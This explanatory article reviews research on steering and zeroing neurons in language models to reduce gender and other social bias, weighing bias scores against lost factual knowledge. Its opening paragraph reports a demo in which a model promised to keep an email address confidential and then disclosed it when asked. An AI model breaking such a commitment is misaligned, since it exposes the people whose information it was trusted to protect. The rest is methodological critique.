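Steering may help where instructions fail. AI Engineer, a conference organiser, describes a demonstration with a tool called Ember, in which a presenter asked a model to keep an email address confidential. The model agreed, then revealed the address as soon as he asked for it. He found a feature related to sensitive information and raised it by about 60%, after which the model refused. One refusal doesn't show how often this would work, or whether the model would also start to withhold harmless information.

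A repair that depends on a live tool also stops working when the tool is shut down. Goodfire released the interface for *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* to the public, but since February 2026 its page has carried a notice that the demo and its API are deprecated. Editing the weights avoids this problem.

Neuron tools are most useful for suggesting causes that the developer would not have thought of. Few people would connect decimals with Bible verses, for example, but the idea suggests specific questions anyone can ask the model, such as whether 160.8 or 160.11 is larger. This test takes only a few minutes, so the developer loses little if the answers contradict the neuron's label. If the answers support it, the developer can compare a neuron edit, a new prompt and fine-tuning on the same unseen questions, and measure what else each fix changes.

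## Using neuron tools to reduce social bias

Several research groups have tried to reduce stereotyping in language models by finding the neurons that contribute to stereotyped outputs and switching them off. This requires no retraining and usually lowers the model's score on a bias test. But some of the same neurons also help the model use gender correctly, such as using "she" for "the woman", and many bias tests don't measure that ability.

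### From paired prompts to bias neurons

The usual method has five steps:

1. Collect pairs of sentences that differ only in the social group, such as "Women are always too sensitive about things" and "Men are always too sensitive about things".
2. Replace the group with a blank and ask the model to fill it in. The gap between the probabilities of the stereotyped answer ("Women") and the other answer ("Men") serves as the measure of bias for that prompt.
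3. Score every neuron by its contribution to the gap, and combine the scores over all prompts.
4. Set the highest-scoring neurons, often called bias neurons, to zero in the running model.
5. Measure bias again on different questions, and test the model's general ability.

Yan Liu and colleagues introduced a score for the third step, integrated gap gradients, in *The Devil is in the Neurons* (2024). It applies integrated gradients to one neuron at a time, with the gap as the target:

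```
gap(z) = P(stereotyped answer | activation = z)
         - P(other answer | activation = z)

score  = (a / m) * sum of gap'(k * a / m) for k = 1 to m

         # a = the neuron's normal activation, m = number of steps
         # gap' = gradient of the gap with respect to the activation
```

A positive score means the neuron widens the gap. With enough steps, the score equals how much the gap would shrink if the user set only this neuron to zero.

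The formula subtracts probabilities rather than logits, so it can rank the wrong neurons highest. For example, of the two invented neurons from the discussion of targets, P raises the logits of "she" and "he" equally after "The nurse said that", while Q raises the logit of "she" and lowers that of "he".

| | Probability gap, "she" minus "he" | Ratio of "she" to "he" |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 19.3 points | 7.2 to 1 |
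| P set to zero | 13.0 points | 7.2 to 1 |
| Q set to zero | 15.1 points | 4.8 to 1 |

P scores 6.3 points and Q scores 4.2, so the method ranks P first, even though P does not favour one pronoun over the other.

*Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) raises two other objections. In a deep model, later layers transform and may suppress the contributions of neurons in low layers, so these neurons tend to have little effect on the final output. The method also handles one pair of words at a time and does not account for relationships between pairs, such as the one between "driver" and "waiter".

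### Evidence that suppression works

Voria, Openja and colleagues (2026) argue in *Tracing Stereotypes in Pre-trained Transformers* that each stereotype depends on only a few neurons. They extracted 1,018 associations, such as young people lacking a work ethic, from CrowS-Pairs, a collection of stereotyped sentences paired with less stereotyped ones. For each association, GPT-4o mini wrote ten prompts with the group left blank, such as "___ are often accused of lacking work ethic". The researchers then applied ordinary integrated gradients to the probability of the missing group. They found an average of 1.3 to 2.5 neurons per association in four versions of BERT.

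The researchers zeroed an average of 13 to 18 neurons for each of nine types of bias, and BERT then gave the stereotyped group a lower probability. The study's measure of the rise in perplexity averaged 1.71 to 2.34 on prompts about the targeted type of bias, and 1.30 to 2.03 on control prompts. In one version of BERT, the two figures were 2.34 and 2.03, so the edit was hardly selective. The control prompts were stereotypes from the other eight types, so they don't show how the edit affected ordinary text. Perplexity also doesn't show which words became more likely, so the edit could have replaced one stereotype with another, for example by shifting probability from "young people" to "immigrants".

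The study's evidence on side effects comes from five software-engineering tasks, such as detecting rude comments. Voria and colleagues write that accuracy stayed within 2–3%, but their table shows average falls of 23 points for classifying sentiment and 20 for classifying tone. These averages combine models fine-tuned for the two tasks, which lost no accuracy, with a BERT model that wasn't, which lost 46 and 40 points. Nobody would use a model without this fine-tuning for these tasks, so the fine-tuned results matter more, and they support the claim that suppression barely reduces accuracy. The researchers didn't test whether suppression also made the models' decisions on these tasks fairer.

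#### Three newer models in four languages

Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2026), in *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, tested integrated gap gradients on three models that follow instructions. They zeroed the 500 highest-scoring neurons and measured bias with BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions. For comparison, they used activation probability entropy, which selects neurons that are active mainly on one kind of biased text and doesn't consider the model's output. The table shows how far the bias score fell:

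| Method and language | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Gemma 3 4B | Olmo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy, all languages | 20% | 1% | 5% |
| Gap gradients, all languages | 85% | 22% | 26% |
| Gap gradients, English | 86% | 11% | 10% |
| Gap gradients, Chinese | 81% | 26% | 45% |
| Gap gradients, German | 106% | 36% | 5% |
| Gap gradients, Filipino | 99% | 17% | 56% |

A fall of more than 100% means that the bias slightly reversed. The entropy method selected at least 747 neurons per type of bias on average, so the larger reductions from gap gradients didn't come from switching off more neurons. In Llama, the entropy method raised the German bias score by 43%.

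The differences between languages are hard to interpret because the tests covered different types of bias. The German questions concern only gender and the Filipino ones only gender and sexual orientation, while the English and Chinese questions cover seven types. The researchers also selected 500 neurons for each language separately, and any two languages shared only 7% to 31% of them. An edit developed on English prompts may therefore work poorly in Filipino.

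The edit also made the models worse at exam questions in the four languages. Accuracy fell by 1.5 percentage points in Olmo, 4.4 in Gemma and 10.3 in Llama, the model whose bias fell most. Llama's accuracy went from 53.5% to 43.2%. Guessing gives about 25% on questions with four options, so Llama lost more than a third of its advantage over guessing.

### Better bias scores for the wrong reasons

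A model can improve its BBQ score by getting worse at answering questions. In one example, a straight man and a gay man are waiting at a doctor's office, and the question asks which of them is sick because of AIDS. The text doesn't give the answer, so the correct choice is "unknown". Gamboa and colleagues calculated the bias score only from ambiguous questions like this one:

```
bias score = (1 - share of "unknown" answers)
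             * (2 * stereotyped answers / answers that name a person - 1)
```

Three invented models show the problem:

| Model | "Unknown" answers | Stereotyped share of the rest | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Often follows stereotypes | 40% | 90% | 0.48 |
| Always answers correctly | 100% | – | 0 |
| Picks an option at random | 33% | 50% | 0 |

The bias score does not distinguish a model that guesses from one that is always right. Llama's score fell from 0.47 to 0.07, but its exam accuracy also fell sharply, so part of the improvement could come from more random answers. BBQ has a second version of each question in which the text does contain the answer. A guessing model would do poorly on those, so they would help to separate a real reduction in bias from random answering.

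The choice of stereotypes may also exaggerate the improvement. The score is a weighted average over the 150 stereotypes on which the unedited model was most biased. An edit that shuffled the model's biases at random, without reducing them overall, would still lower the average bias on these 150, because few of them would land at the top again. Zeroing 500 random neurons would show how large this effect is, but Gamboa and colleagues don't report this control.

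### GKnow: stereotypes and facts in the same neurons

In *GKnow* (May 2026), Veloso and Schütze tested how suppression affects a model's knowledge of gender. They distinguish factual gender, which is part of a word's meaning, from stereotypical gender, which is only an assumption. A model should continue "The sister is nice, isn't" with "she" because a sister is female, but continuing "The nurse is nice, isn't" with "she" relies on a stereotype. Their benchmark has 91,490 prompts of both kinds, of which they used 6,992.

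Researchers first compared circuits, the sets of connections between attention heads and MLP blocks that preserve at least 80% of a model's behaviour on a task. In Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit found with stereotype prompts, such as "The nurse identifies as", was fully sufficient for prompts with a pronoun, such as "She identifies as". The model evidently uses many of the same parts to handle gender assumed from a stereotype and gender stated by a pronoun.

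#### Zeroing 50 neurons

For the neuron experiment, Veloso and Schütze used prompts like "The gender of the nurturing person is?" They used integrated gradients to score how much each neuron contributed to the probability of the stereotyped answer, and zeroed the 50 highest-scoring neurons in Llama. They then compared three possible answers to each prompt: the expected gender, the opposite gender and a neutral word ("they" or "person").

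| Answer | Stereotype prompts, before | After | Factual prompts, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected gender | 67.7% | 47.0% | 91.5% | 79.9% |
| Opposite gender | 28.9% | 23.8% | 7.2% | 12.4% |
| Neutral word | 3.4% | 29.2% | 1.3% | 7.8% |

This edit would look successful if it were tested only on stereotype prompts. The stereotyped answer lost more than 20 points, and it was the model's top answer on 52.5% of the prompts instead of 78.8%. But those prompts don't cover sisters or women, so they wouldn't reveal the loss of nearly 12 points on factual gender. The score on StereoSet, a widely used bias benchmark, also moved slightly in the desired direction, although the change wasn't statistically significant.

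Even the improvement on stereotype prompts is doubtful. The edit made both the stereotyped gender and the opposite gender less likely, so the model still favoured the stereotype by about 2.0 to 1, compared with 2.3 to 1 before. On factual prompts, the model favoured the correct gender by about 12.8 to 1 before the edit and 6.5 to 1 after it. By this measure, the edit weakened the model's knowledge of gender far more than its stereotypes.

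Most of the change on stereotype prompts was a shift toward the neutral word, such as "they" or "person". A fairness team sometimes wants this, because "they" is a good pronoun for a nurse whose gender is unknown. But "person" doesn't answer a question about someone's gender, and "The nurse is nice, isn't they" is ungrammatical. One would have to read the completed sentences to judge the shift.

The percentages also leave out any probability that moved to other words, since they add up to 100% and so evidently compare only the three answers. On similar prompts in the training set, Llama gave the expected gender word a probability of only about 8% to 12%. Veloso and Schütze looked at other words in a separate test on Olmo 7B, where they zeroed just five neurons and listed the ten likeliest next tokens for prompts such as "The nurse is nice, isn't". The edit damaged the model's grammar as well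 as changing its choice of pronoun, as personal pronouns in these lists fell from 308 to 130 while base-form verbs rose from 232 to 344.

#### Random, unshared and averaged neurons

Zeroing 50 random neurons in Llama changed no figure by more than 0.02 points, so the damage depends on which neurons are zeroed.

Veloso and Schütze also zeroed only the top-ranked neurons that appeared in the stereotype set and in none of the others. The stereotyped answer became 0.3 points more likely, and none of the model's first choices changed. Zeroing the neurons that seemed specific to stereotypes therefore did almost nothing, so the shared neurons must account for nearly all of the effect of zeroing the full stereotype set.

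In the third experiment, they replaced the 50 activations with their means instead of zero. Llama's preference for the stereotype again fell to about 2.0 to 1, but the expected answer on factual prompts fell by only 3.3 points, and few answers became neutral. This supports a suggestion in *The Devil is in the Neurons* that a more refined method than zeroing might work better. In Olmo, however, mean ablation lowered the stereotyped answer by 13.9 points and the factually correct one by 32.5, so developers can't assume that a method that largely preserves factual answers in one model will do so in another.

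#### Why the neurons overlap

Neuron 8077 in Olmo's last layer shows how the overlap can arise. Its output vector makes "handsome" and "Brothers" more likely and "she", "her" and "woman" less likely. It ranked highly for pronouns after names, after words such as "sister" and after stereotyped jobs. Earlier layers may represent Mary as a woman because of her name and a nurse as a woman because of a stereotype. A neuron this late in the model may simply help turn either representation into a pronoun, in which case ablating it would affect both kinds of prediction.

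Attribution scores may be high for such neurons because these neurons act directly on the output. Gamboa and colleagues found most of Llama's bias neurons in the last two layers, which fits this explanation. If the explanation is correct, suppressing these neurons would make the model less likely to express a stereotype without removing the association behind it.

Judging by the reported percentages, GKnow's neuron experiments used only 80 stereotype prompts and 182 factual ones, all in English. Veloso and Schütze also didn't use integrated gap gradients. A score based on the gap might have selected fewer neurons that promote both genders, though it wouldn't exclude them all, as the example of P and Q shows.

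### Suppressing neurons only when needed

If a neuron is useful in most contexts, one option is to suppress it only when the model is about to produce something biased. Nadeem, Dras and Naseem proposed this in *Fairness Evaluation and Inference Level Mitigation in LLMs* (October 2025), before GKnow appeared. Their method estimates how biased the current turn of a conversation is and how strongly bias from earlier turns persists, then multiplies the activations of the selected neurons by a factor called a gate.

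They compared this with permanent suppression and with simply changing the prompt. These are the average bias scores over six types of bias on BBQ, where lower is better:

| Method | Mistral 7B | DeepSeek 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 39.6 | 35.2 |
| Changed prompt | 33.3 | 28.2 |
| Permanent suppression | 27.9 | 33.7 |
| Conditional suppression | 23.3 | 21.4 |

In DeepSeek, changing the prompt worked better than permanently suppressing neurons. Conditional suppression had the lowest average score in both models, but not the lowest score for every type of bias. In Mistral, for example, permanent suppression did better on gender, scoring 21.5 against 26.4 for conditional suppression.

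The main argument for the conditional method is that it preserves more of the model's ability. It scored 0.93 for knowledge and 0.90 for coherence, compared with 0.61 and 0.65 for permanent suppression. The researchers relied largely on other language models as judges. The knowledge score is the share of texts that show no loss of knowledge, so a model could score well on it and still use the wrong pronoun for someone's sister.

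The published formula doesn't match this description of the method:

```
gate = sigmoid(1.0 * current bias + 0.8 * persistent bias)
new activation = gate * old activation
```

The sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and larger inputs give larger outputs. If both bias scores lie between 0 and 1, the gate is 0.5 when there is no bias and about 0.86 when bias is at its maximum. The formula therefore suppresses neurons most when there is no bias. Reversing the signs would make suppression increase with bias, but the gate would still halve the activations in unbiased text. The paper's appendix describes thresholds below which the method leaves neurons unchanged, so the code may work differently from the formula and is worth checking before using the method.

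Even a gate that works as intended can't separate a fact from a stereotype in the same sentence. In "The nurse told his wife that", the model has to use the fact that this nurse is a man without relying on the stereotype about nurses. If one neuron contributes to both, suppressing it at that moment affects both.

### Testing whether the meaning survives

A second approach is to ask people whether an edited model still says what it should. *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (You, Nikeghbal and Diesner, May 2026) takes this approach. The researchers looked for neurons that were more active on masculine, feminine or gender-neutral sentences than on the other two kinds. They then switched off the neurons for two of these forms and asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B to rewrite sentences in the third.

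Two people judged 200 rewritten sentences from the normal models and 200 from the edited ones:

| Judgement | Annotator | Normal | Edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sentence has the requested gender | First | 85.4% | 99.0% |
| | Second | 86.9% | 94.4% |
| The main idea survives | First | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| | Second | 93.4% | 85.9% |

Both annotators found that the edit gave better control over gender, but they disagreed about whether it preserved meaning. The first thought that every edited sentence kept its meaning, while the second rejected 14% of them. You et al. describe this as a minor trade-off that depends on the annotator. Two annotators are too few to show whose judgement is more typical. Asking a more detailed question, such as whether the sentence still describes the same person doing the same thing, might reduce the disagreement.

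Some of the effects are also very small. When Qwen rewrote sentences in the feminine form, the edit raised the share of feminine words by 0.17 percentage points on the larger dataset. For neutral rewrites on the smaller dataset, none of the three methods tested fully achieved the intended change.

This experiment tests whether a user can control the grammatical and lexical gender of a sentence, not whether the model stops assuming that nurses are women. It therefore complements GKnow's results without contradicting them.

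### Where the studies differ

The studies reach different conclusions partly because they define success differently:

| Study | Models | Measure of bias or control | Measure of preserved ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voria and colleagues | BERT | Perplexity on stereotyped prompts | Five software-engineering tasks |
| Gamboa and colleagues | Llama 3.1, Gemma 3, Olmo 3 | Answers to ambiguous questions | Exam questions |
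| Veloso and Schütze | Llama 3.1, Olmo | Probability of the stereotyped answer | Factual gender |
| Nadeem and colleagues | Mistral, DeepSeek | Bias scores, with language models as judges | Knowledge, fluency, coherence and faithfulness |
| You and colleagues | Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 | Gendered words in rewritten sentences | Human judgement of meaning |

The choice of model matters, as the range from 22% to 85% in the multilingual study shows. But it can't explain all the differences in results, because three of the studies used a version of Llama-3.1-8B. The favourable and critical results on this model are more similar than they first appear. Gamboa and colleagues cut its bias score by 85% but made it much worse at exams, and Veloso and Schütze made it give fewer stereotyped answers but damaged its knowledge of gender.

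The scoring method also changes where researchers find the neurons. You and colleagues compared activations on different kinds of sentences and, on their larger dataset, located most gender neurons in the first few layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Gamboa and colleagues measured effects on the output and found bias neurons mainly in the last two layers of the same model. Both findings can be right, because early neurons may respond to gendered words in the text while late ones may help to produce such words.

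The largest disagreement is over what counts as preserved ability. A debiased model can classify software requirements as well as before but be worse at distinguishing "he" from "she". The most relevant test covers abilities likely to share neurons with the bias. For gender, these include pronouns, family words and names. For religion, they would include facts about beliefs and holidays, and for age, facts about which illnesses are more common in older people.

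### What to measure before using an edit

A team that plans to use such an edit should make at least these measurements, in addition to the general tests of a ranking:

1. **Where the probability goes.** Report the stereotyped answer, the opposite answer, a neutral answer and all remaining words, using the model's original probabilities. Also report the ratio of the first two, which shows whether the preference itself has changed.
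2. **Matching facts.** For every stereotype prompt, include one in which the text states the gender, such as "The nurse told his wife that". The full GKnow benchmark has enough factual prompts for a precise estimate. With only 182 prompts, a model that made no mistakes could still have a true error rate of about 1.6%.
3. **Questions with an answer.** Use both versions of the BBQ questions. The edited model should choose "unknown" when the text leaves the answer open and name the right person when it doesn't, including when the right answer happens to fit a stereotype.
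4. **New stereotypes.** Measure bias on prompts that played no part in choosing either the neurons or the stereotypes to target.
5. **Every language and group separately.** An average can hide a group for which bias has increased, as it did for German when Gamboa and colleagues used the entropy method on Llama.
6. **Ordinary use.** Have several people compare complete answers from the original and edited models without knowing which is which. They should check grammar and meaning as well as bias.
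7. **A simpler remedy.** Run the same tests on the unedited model with an instruction not to assume anyone's gender, religion or background. If the instruction reduces bias as much and preserves more factual knowledge, there is no reason to edit the neurons.
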